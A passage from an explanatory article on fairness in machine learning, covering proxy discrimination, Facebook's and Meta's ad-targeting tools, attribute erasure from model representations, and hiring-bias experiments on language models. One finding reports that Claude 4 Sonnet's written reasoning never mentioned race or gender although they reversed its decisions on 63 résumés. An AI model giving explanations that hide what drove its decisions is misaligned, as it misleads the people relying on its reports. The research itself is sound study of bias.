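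The effect may be too small to notice in a test. In nine comparisons, Zhang and Sun changed the attribute for every person in their test data, and none of their networks' decisions changed. Ordinary networks kept the same decision for 26% to 97% of people. Zhang and Sun's networks were on average about 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones, and most of that loss came from one dataset about reoffending, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

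| | Weights covered | Inputs covered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing weights, or leaving the attribute out | All | All | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Set-Based Prompting | All | All prompts with marked options | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Zhang and Sun's training | Those reached from a fair start | All | On average, for small updates |
| Testing a finished model | One setting | Those in the test | Exact for those inputs |

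A network that meets the paper's definition computes a function of x alone. Blinding is a simpler way to ensure this, because it works for all weights and needs no verification, but the paper doesn't include it in its comparisons.

### A checklist for reading the theorem

Several questions help to establish what a particular guarantee leaves out:

- Which transformations does it cover? Set-Based Prompting covers the order of the options, but rewording a résumé or changing a surname can still change the result.
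- Do the transformations preserve the right answer? Reordering a list of applicants usually does, but reordering the paragraphs of a report may not.
- Does the label appear anywhere else? A number inside an option or the date of an application can reveal the original order.
- What happens before the network receives its input? If a recruiter passes on only the first fifty applications, order has already affected the outcome.
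- Does the theorem cover the whole network? *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model whose final layers treat all options alike. The researchers still expected its answers to depend on order, because an earlier part of the model gives each option a different position.
- How do scores become decisions? *DeciForm* (2026) notes that even with equivariant scores, the chosen answer is invariant only if the rule for breaking ties ignores the order of the list.
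- How exact is the arithmetic? *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) states that its guarantees hold "up to rounding" and tests them with a set tolerance.
- Is the outcome any good? A network that rejects every applicant satisfies every invariance theorem, and demographic parity as well.

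## Can a model act on an attribute it was never given?

A model can act on a missing attribute if its other inputs reveal it. Suppose a function g computes a person's sex a from their other features x. Any rule f(x, a) that uses sex then gives the same result as f(x, g(x)), which needs only x. A flexible enough network can therefore learn the rule without sex as an input. The invariance theorem still holds for this network, but the network can treat men and women differently.

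In practice, the other features usually reveal an attribute only in part, and a model may or may not use what they reveal.

### Correlating with an attribute and using it

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. "Zip code is a proxy for race" is a claim about data, that one could predict race from zip codes. "The model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a claim about how the model makes decisions. Tschantz warns that there are many ways to measure association, so an auditor who has to show only the first kind of claim could label a great many features as proxies.

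*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) formally defines the second claim. Its main example is a bank that receives loan applications from four zip codes. For simplicity, suppose the zip codes are equally large, everyone in W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. Half of each group is keen to get a loan.

| Whom the bank accepts | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Proxy use of race |
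|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Everyone in W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% | No |
| Keen applicants in W1 and W2, reluctant ones in B1 and B2 | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The last rule satisfies demographic parity, but it offers loans to Black applicants only if they don't much want them. Acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish it from the harmless rule above.

Under the definition, a program has proxy use of an attribute if one of its intermediate results meets two conditions:

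- The result and the attribute determine each other.
- Changing the result, with everything else fixed, can change the decision.

The last rule must compute whether an applicant lives in B1 or B2. The answer and the applicant's race determine each other, and changing the answer reverses the decision. The rule that accepts W1 and B1 has no such step, because knowing only that an applicant lives in one of those two zip codes doesn't reveal their race.

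The first condition must hold in both directions. Race can be inferred from a full zip code, but the full zip code can't be inferred from race. If a one-way link were enough, the harmless rule would count as proxy use just because it uses zip codes. So would most machine-learning models, since a large set of inputs together will predict almost any attribute.

Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also measure their strength. For an intermediate result X and an attribute Z, the strength is

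1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example, the strength is 1 for "B1 or B2", 0.5 for the full zip code and 0 for "W1 or B1". They measure influence as the chance that a decision changes when the intermediate result of a randomly chosen person replaces the applicant's own. For the last rule in the table, this is 0.5. An analyst chooses a threshold for each measure, and a person then judges whether any proxy use that turns up is acceptable.

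### Why the definition looks inside the program

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's decisions can meet four reasonable requirements, because a proxy's effect can cancel out. Let r be race, coded as 0 or 1, let p be an indicator for B1 and B2 that always equals r, and let k be keenness, which is independent of race.

1. A model that computes k + p − r should count as using race, because race is an input that changes the score.
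2. Replacing r with an exact substitute shouldn't change the verdict, so k + p − p should count as well.
3. Dropping an input that has no effect shouldn't change the verdict either. Since k + p − p always equals k, p has no effect, and k alone should count.
4. But a model whose inputs are all independent of race should not count, and k is independent of race.

Their definition avoids the contradiction because it applies to the program as written. Under it, k + p − p involves proxy use but k does not, although the two always give the same score. The invariance theorems, by contrast, concern only the function that a network computes. To apply the definition, an auditor needs the program itself and data that record the protected attribute.

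### Two uninformative features that reveal sex together

Suppose 100 people at a company with two warehouses apply for promotion:

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| North warehouse | 25 women | 25 men |
| South warehouse | 25 men | 25 women |

Half the applicants in each warehouse and half of those on each shift are women. Neither warehouse nor shift alone helps predict an applicant's sex, but the two together determine it.

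Even a very simple model can exploit this. If it gives one point for working in the South warehouse and one for working nights, and promotes everyone with two points, it promotes 25 women and no men. By Datta and colleagues' measure, this result is only a weak proxy for sex, with a strength of about 0.21, because it misses half of the women. A model that checks whether someone works days in the North warehouse or nights in the South warehouse has a perfect proxy.

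A designer who checks the features in the warehouse example one at a time will find no proxy. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, instead train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the permitted features and use its accuracy to measure proxy strength. In the warehouse example, a suitable classifier would predict sex correctly every time. Some of their experiments weaken the proxies by repeatedly removing the single feature most similar to the attribute. In the warehouse example, that procedure would provide no basis for choosing either feature, since both have zero correlation with sex, although removing either one would solve the problem.

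Inferring someone's sex improves a model's predictions only if recorded outcomes differ between men and women who otherwise match, for example because past managers rated women lower. Ceccon and colleagues tested how proxies interact with biased outcomes on seven datasets, altering the training data but not the test data. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and varied the strength of the proxies. Having few examples of the disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while proxies combined with biased outcomes could do much more.

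### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A lawsuit led to an unusually direct test of blinding on a large commercial system. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change several tools, including Lookalike Audiences, which takes an advertiser's list of people, called the source audience, and finds other users who resemble them.

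For housing, employment and credit ads, Facebook introduced a modified version of its Lookalike Audiences tool called Special Ad Audiences. It doesn't consider users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the profile field "interested in". This list includes zip code, one of the best-known proxies for race, but not race itself. The tool still compares users' online behaviour.

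*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions using deliberately skewed source audiences built from public voter records. For the gender test, each source contained 10,000 New York voters, and the share of men ranged from none to all. The researchers gave each source to both versions, which returned audiences of about 2.3 million people, and showed both audiences the same neutral ad for Google's search engine. Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the gender and age of the people who saw it. The ads ran between October and December 2019, after the deadline for Facebook's changes.

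| Source audience | Measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only women | Women among those reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Only men | Men among those reached | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Only people aged 18–24 | Average age of those reached | 21.9 | 21.9 |

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In one example, a Lookalike audience built from white voters had a reach of 397,000. Excluding a separate list of 900,000 white voters reduced this to 360,000. The 37,000 people removed were 46% of the 81,000 people on that list whom the ad could reach. Comparing this share with the share for a list of Black voters showed which group the tool favoured.

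| Source audience | Tool | Share of Black list included | Share of white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, removing the fields didn't reduce the racial skew. For the Black source audience, the gap grew from 45 to 50 percentage points, and for the white one it stayed at 25. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new source lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with Special Ad Audiences. These figures are less conclusive than those for gender, because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race is unknown. But *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* also found racial bias in Special Ad audiences in 2021.

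A source audience made up only of women is an extreme test, because sex is the most obvious thing its members share and the tool is likely to pick up on behaviour that reveals it. The researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which an employer looks for people similar to its current staff. They uploaded every possible Facebook staff email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When a job ad was shown to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached in the first audience and 15% in the second.

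Sapiezynski and colleagues found what one would expect from a system that ignores the listed fields but has plenty of other data. They don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly.

Facebook's delivery system, which decides who in an audience sees an ad, also introduced a skew. When the researchers targeted two job ads at the same roughly balanced Special Ad audience, 72% of the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

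### What Meta has changed since

The US government sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in June 2022 and settled the case the same month. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also built the Variance Reduction System, which measures who sees an ad and corrects imbalances in that audience.

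*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works. It compares each group's share of an ad's views with that group's share of all ad views among the people eligible to see the ad. If men and women each account for half of all ad views but men account for only 40% of this ad's views, the "variance" is ½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users in the auctions that decide which ad they see. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

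The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's gender or race. From these inputs, it predicts which adjustment will reduce the imbalance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the effect is the same as using the attributes directly. Special Ad Audiences failed because users' other data reveal their group, and the new system relies on that same fact to make delivery more even.

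Imana and colleagues tested the system on 36 pairs of ads, running one ad in each pair with it and one without. They switched it on by labelling ads for other products as housing ads. In all 18 tests, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups saw less of the ad.

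They also found gaps in the settlement's targets:

- The targets count views instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.
- The targets count ads instead of views. For race, 19% of the larger housing ads may exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of political ads, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all views.

Meta volunteered to extend the system to employment and credit ads (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*), but it seems to have much less effect there. Without the system, Black users received 60–65% of the hair-product ad's views. Their share fell to 43–44% when Imana and colleagues labelled the ad as a housing ad, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as an employment or credit ad.

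The Justice Department said in January 2023 that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. A copy of Meta's help page from June 26, kept by ConductAtlas (2026), still lists special categories for housing, employment, and financial products and services (which replaced credit).

### Networks that infer sex in order to be fair

Ordinary networks can also equalise outcomes by inferring who belongs to which group. In the demographic parity example, each group has 100 applicants. In group 0, 40 people have 6 points. In group 1, 10 people have 6 points and 30 have 5. Accepting people with 6 points from group 0 and people with at least 5 from group 1 gives both groups an acceptance rate of 40%. Applying this rule requires identifying which group the applicants with 5 points belong to. If the inputs reveal the group, penalising unequal acceptance rates during training favours models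 that infer it.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, showed that this happens in networks that classify photographs of faces. They used nine yes-or-no labels, such as "male", "young" and "attractive". In each of 72 experiments, a network predicted one label while another served as the protected attribute. The network never received the protected attribute as an input, but training included a penalty for violating demographic parity. They trained each network with twelve penalty strengths, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the protected attribute from its last layer.

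In 71 of the 72 experiments, stronger penalties were associated with the protected attribute being easier to read, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, the strongest penalties raised the accuracy of reading sex by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

A readable attribute is a proxy in Tschantz's first sense, so the researchers also tested whether the network used it. They trained another network with two outputs, f(x) for the task and g(x) for sex, and looked for numbers a₁ and a₂ such that

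f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

gave the same decisions as the fair network. The match was about as close as between two fair networks trained from different random starting weights. In other words, the fair network behaved like an ordinary one that adds or deducts points for apparent sex.

They then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other sex. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of the decisions, whereas retraining with new starting weights changed about 7%. The replacement was done in a reconstruction, so it cannot prove that the original network treated a particular person differently. The effect was also much smaller when the networks predicted whether people were smiling, a task where the penalty had reduced the gap only from about 15 to 10 points.

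The result concerns methods that adjust a model's outputs or its training labels. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect it to hold for methods that remove the attribute from the representation.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this behaviour. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, credit Divol and Gaucher with proving that, when the attribute is unavailable, the most accurate prediction that satisfies demographic parity implicitly infers it. Besides the ordinary prediction, it uses the quantity

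Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x) / P(group 1) − P(group 0 | x) / P(group 0).

If the groups are equally large and someone's features indicate an 80% chance of being in group 1, Δ is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. If their features carry no information about their group, Δ is 0 and their prediction needs no correction. A model that achieves demographic parity with the highest possible accuracy must therefore take group membership into account, unless the features carry no information about it.

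### Fairness with respect to an estimated attribute

Companies often don't know people's race or sex and have to estimate it, as Meta does with race. A system that is fair with respect to the estimate may still be unfair with respect to the true attribute.

Random mistakes in estimating people's groups make disparities look smaller than they are. Suppose an ad should go equally to two groups, but one receives 65% of the views, so the variance is 15%. If the estimate of each viewer's group is right 80% of the time, the favored group appears to receive 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% of the views. The measured variance is then 9%, which would be within a 10% limit. If the estimate is right 98% of the time, as for sex in the face photographs, the measured variance is 14.4%. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025) found that audits can miss skew if they don't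 account for these errors, and proposed a way to correct for them.

Mistakes that are not random can hide a gap completely. Suppose an estimate based on surname and zip code is right for 80 of 100 people in each group, and a lender accepts the following numbers:

| | Estimated group 0 | Estimated group 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group 0 | 44 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 58 of 100 |
| True group 1 | 6 of 20 | 36 of 80 | 42 of 100 |
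| All | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The acceptance rates are exactly equal for the estimated groups but differ by 16 percentage points for the true ones. With the same estimated groups, the true gap could be as large as 40 points without changing the measured rates. The true groups' rates are also equal if, among people in the same estimated group, the chance of acceptance doesn't depend on their true group. This condition can easily fail when the estimate is based on zip codes, because people who live where their group is rare may differ from the rest of the group in income or education.

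Corrections based on an estimated attribute have the same weakness. Generali Lince and colleagues report that correcting each group's predictions as if a guessed attribute were the true one generally fails to achieve fairness. In their illustration, the original gap remained. A lender that estimates race would therefore need at least a sample of applicants who have stated their race, to compare acceptance rates for the true groups.

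## Can an attribute be erased from a model's internal representation?

An attribute can in principle be erased completely from the representations of a known population. But current methods either prevent only one kind of classifier from recovering the attribute or achieve full erasure under conditions that training may not meet. Theorems show that full erasure reduces accuracy when outcomes differ between groups, and that erasure for one population may fail for another. Erasure is meant for systems like Facebook's ad tool, where the fields the company had removed could still be inferred from the remaining data.

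### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure gives every group the same average representation. The standard method, LEACE, does this with the smallest possible average squared change. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction from the representation.

Suppose a model stores three numbers about each of 50 men and 50 women. The third number averages 5 for men and 3 for women and is unrelated to the other two. LEACE replaces it with 4 for everyone and leaves the first two numbers as they were:

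| First two numbers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 25 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 25 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 25 |

The average representation is (0, 0) for both men and women, so every weighted sum of the two numbers also has the same average for both. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A nonlinear classifier can learn this rule and identify everyone's sex.

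Even a linear rule can beat guessing here. The rule "a man if the two numbers add up to more than 1" is right for 75 of the 100 people. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind LEACE, which concerns convex losses, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression. A linear model minimises such a loss by giving everyone the same score. The guarantee therefore covers linear classifiers trained in the usual ways, but not every possible linear rule.

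*Erasing the Wrong Thing* compared how well linear and nonlinear classifiers could recover an erased attribute, using photographs of faces, 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, linear classifiers had an average ranking accuracy of 54% to 55% on new photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Nonlinear classifiers reached 86% to 90%.

### The price of full erasure

Fully erasing an attribute for a population requires the representation to be statistically independent of it, which means that each possible representation is equally common in every group. No classifier can then infer the attribute from the representation alone, and any decision based only on the representation satisfies demographic parity for that population.

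Erasing the attribute limits how useful the representation can be. In the earlier hiring example, 60 of 100 applicants in one group were qualified and 30 of 100 in the other. A classifier that uses a fully erased representation must accept the same number k from each group, so it makes at least |k − 60| mistakes in the first group and |k − 30| in the second. These add up to at least 30, so it can be right about at most 170 of the 200 applicants.

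*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit in bits of information. If X is the original representation, A the attribute and Z the erased representation, then full erasure implies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the information that Z keeps about X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute A is known. The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that each value occurs in only one group, so X reveals A exactly. The limit is then H(X) − H(A), and erasing a yes-or-no attribute need not remove more than one bit of information about X.

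The paper suggests that reaching the limit requires the groups to have matching distributions, apart from the names of the values. But a random map can reach it without this condition. Suppose half of group 0 is strong and half weak, while 90% of group 1 is strong and 10% weak. The map gives everyone one of three codes:

| Code | Share of each group | Who gets it in group 0 | Who gets it in group 1 |
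|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | All the strong | Some of the strong |
| 2 | 40% | Most of the weak | The rest of the strong |
| 3 | 10% | The rest of the weak | All the weak |

The codes are equally common in both groups, so they reveal nothing about group membership. Anyone who knows a person's code and group can work out whether that person is strong, so the map reaches the limit of about 0.73 bits. But an employer who sees only the code cannot tell the weak people in group 0 with code 2 from the strong people in group 1. If the groups are the same size, the employer will be wrong about at least 20% of people. The limit measures all the information that survives, including information that people can use only if they know the attribute.

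### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

Nonlinear methods try to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible. Approximate matching can leave small differences between the averages, so one version of the method applies linear erasure first.

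Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the representation gradually. Each round has two steps:

1. A small network rewrites the representation to reduce its dependence on the attribute while preserving its dependence on the original representation and, if available, the labels for a task such as predicting someone's profession.
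2. A second calculation makes the remaining useful information easier for the next round's network to find, without making the attribute more visible.

The method measures dependence with HSIC, which detects nonlinear relationships and, with suitable settings, is zero only for independent variables. Erasure stops when the best of several nonlinear classifiers predicts the attribute little better than always guessing the larger group. In the main comparisons, the best earlier methods still left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above that level.

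Comparing the rounds shows how much usefulness is lost with each further reduction. The loss was greater when Obliviator had no task labels, or when the training data linked the attribute to the task, for example when 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. With DeepSeek, a newer language model, and labels for people's professions, Obliviator removed gender with only a small loss in predicting profession. The loss therefore depends partly on how a model arranges its information, as well as on how gender and profession are related in the world.

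*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses an autoencoder, which is trained to compress a representation and then reconstruct it. The encoder produces the erased representation Z. The decoder receives both Z and the person's attribute, so it can reconstruct the original representation even if Z doesn't contain the attribute. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between Z and the attribute.

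The paper proves that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is exactly independent of the attribute, then Z keeps as much information as full erasure permits. The proof assumes that the original representation combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it. This assumption is strong for sex or race, which are related to education and occupation. Training is also not guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence.

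The researchers compared the method with Obliviator on short biographies, removing gender while trying to preserve profession. The table shows how accurately classifiers could predict gender and profession from the representations after erasure.

| Language model | Gender | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
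| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, 56% is close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. The higher figure for LLaMA shows that some information about gender remained. The autoencoder never used profession labels, so its advantage did not come from training on the task. The paper warns that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", partly because erasing too little can create false confidence.

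### When one further fact reveals the attribute

Even when an attribute has been fully erased from a representation, the representation can reveal it to someone who knows one more fact. In the earlier example of a company with two warehouses, half the workers in each warehouse were women, but warehouse and shift together determined everyone's sex. If the company releases only each worker's warehouse, the release is independent of sex, but anyone who also knows the workers' shifts can work out their sex.

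Let W and Z be independent fair coin tosses, recorded as bits, and release their exclusive-or, E = W ⊕ Z, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. E alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can recover Z exactly, because Z = E ⊕ W. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage.

In the exclusive-or example, a designer could prevent the leak by releasing nothing, but a useful release cannot always avoid it. The paper proves that if the task and the attribute are related, a representation that is independent of the attribute but informative about the task must leak information about the attribute to anyone who knows the right answer to the task.

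The paper's study of 19,237 chest X-rays illustrates the linear version of this theorem. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, so that it averages 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without one. Linear erasure has to make these two averages equal. If the score still separates the two diagnoses by 1, images with a tube must score 0.77 less on average than images with the same diagnosis but no tube, which reveals the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

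The paper therefore proposes equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis. This accepts that a diagnosis makes a tube more or less likely, and tries to hide only what the image adds. The table shows ranking accuracy for the X-ray model RAD-DINO:

| | Before erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
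| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Tube, from the representation alone | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a ranking accuracy of 88.6%. The last row shows that the representation adds information beyond the diagnosis, though an auditor who compared the 88.6% with the 80.4% after LEACE might conclude that it adds nothing. Erasure within each diagnosis recovered most of the linear classifier's lost accuracy without making the leak worse. Neither method stopped nonlinear classifiers from predicting the tube.

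An employer faces a similar choice between making a representation independent of sex overall, which fits demographic parity, and making it independent of sex among equally qualified people, which fits equal error rates.

### Other populations and other tasks

A company may want to erase an attribute from a representation once and then use that representation for many purposes. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this approach cannot guarantee fairness in every later use. They call a representation fair if every decision rule that uses it is fair, even one chosen by a malicious user.

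Demographic parity can fail when the population changes. Suppose erasure gives everyone the value 0 or 1, and half of each group has each value. A later vacancy attracts only people with a 1 from group A and only people with a 0 from group B. An employer who accepts everyone with a 1 then hires only from group A.

The proof works for any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike. Such a rule accepts someone in one group and rejects someone in the other, and a pool made up equally of people like these two has the largest possible gap. That example is extreme, but ordinary changes matter too. Lechner and colleagues describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch that receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. The designer of the representation cannot know in advance who will apply to each branch.

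Equal error rates can fail even when the population stays the same. Suppose we can use a representation to predict perfectly who would be a good nurse and who would be a good driver. If every rule must have equal error rates on both tasks, then so must a rule that chooses nurses using the driver prediction, and one that chooses drivers using the nurse prediction.

- When the employer uses the driver prediction to choose nurses, equal error rates require both groups to have the same ratio of people good at both jobs to people good only at nursing. The ratio of people good at neither to people good only at driving must also match.
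- When the employer uses the nurse prediction to choose drivers, the ratio of people good at both to people good only at driving must match, as must the ratio of people good at neither to people good only at nursing.

All four kinds of people therefore make up the same share of each group, so the groups have equal shares of good nurses and of good drivers. If the groups differ in either share, no representation can both allow perfect predictions and guarantee equal error rates for the two tasks. The paper doesn't say so, but the theorem needs an exception for tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will default.

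These results rule out a guarantee for every use, but not a representation that works well for a known population and task, or one that happens to transfer well to others.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Experiments with language models show how much a test's setting can matter. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the résumés of information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest that the same person was Black or White, and male or female. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

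With short prompts, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates below about 2 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt also included a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from a public careers page. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

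The commercial models' gap disappeared when they gave reasons before answering, but came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points across the experiments. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing language about diversity from the Meta careers page text, in case it was causing the bias, left gaps of similar size.

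The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, changing the name and pronouns reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but none of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender as a factor.

Removing names doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another test replaced the names on the résumés with membership of a college's alumni technology network. It compared Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with Georgetown University and Emory University, which are in the same cities but have mostly White students. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This test alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race, because a college can also suggest prestige or a field of study.

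### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also changed the open models' internal representations while they read the résumés. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find one direction associated with race and another with gender. For a representation v and a direction u of length 1, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' average values along u. If these averages are 30 and 28, the edit sets the value to 29 for everyone. Setting it to 0 instead, far from either average, would be a more drastic change. In early trials, that simpler method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers applied the edit to every token in every layer, for race and gender together.

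The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in every case. It also worked for the college affiliations, even though the researchers had found the race direction using other data. This supports their view that race explains at least part of the models' response to the colleges.

However, the method has no guarantee like LEACE's. To limit damage to the Gemma-3 models, the researchers divide each coordinate of the difference between the group averages by its standard deviation before computing u, so u may not point along the true difference. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, u points along (1, 1). The edit then leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5), which a linear classifier could use.

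The next table shows how much general ability the models lose, measured by the share of MMLU questions they answer correctly. It also shows the share of candidates the models would interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
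| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, which is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower group's rate adds only 6 points to the average, but this model's average rose by 13.5 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. Employers should therefore check how an edit affects decisions about all candidates, as well as the gaps between groups.

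### Demographic effects across many models

A larger study found bias in the same direction for race and gender, but in the opposite direction for disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's demographic attributes instead of suggesting them through names. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

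These are relative differences, not percentage points. If a model selects 50% of men, selecting women 13% more often means selecting 56.5% of women. Mistral interviewed 40% of candidates, and an 11-point gap centered on that rate, roughly 45% against 34%, would be a larger relative difference.

In past experiments with human employers, Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White candidates, disabled candidates received 41% fewer than others, and women received 4% more than men. The models reversed the racial gap, reduced the penalty for disability and increased the advantage for women.

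To find out where these effects came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment, the later training that makes models follow instructions and human preferences. Before alignment, the models barely responded to anything in the profiles. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. It also increased the weight given to qualifications by 235% to 352%, so race and gender became somewhat more important relative to qualifications, while disability became less important.

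A model may also represent people differently inside even when its outputs are equal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three small open models that distinguished experts' statements from beginners'. They added phrases such as "I'm a woman" to work-related questions and measured where the representations fell along this direction. The position varied with users' stated race even when the reading level of the answers hardly did. The pattern differed between models. For example, Gemma-2-2B placed White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B placed Hispanic and Black users relatively high. Stating the user's occupation often reduced the differences.

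When the researchers pushed Gemma-2-2B's representations along this direction towards "expert", the share of candidates it would hire rose from 50% to 75%. Pushing them the other way reduced it to 25%. This shows that the direction can affect hiring decisions, but not that demographic differences along it change ordinary decisions. A test that finds equal hiring rates in one setting may therefore miss differences that matter in another, as happened with Karvonen and Marks's short prompts.

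Erasing a fixed list of attributes also has limits. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender, each with two categories. An employer who copied their method would have no reason to expect it to remove a penalty for disability.

### What is proved and what is measured

| Method | What is proved | What is only measured |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Linear models trained with a convex loss gain nothing on the data used for fitting | Leakage on new data and to nonlinear classifiers |
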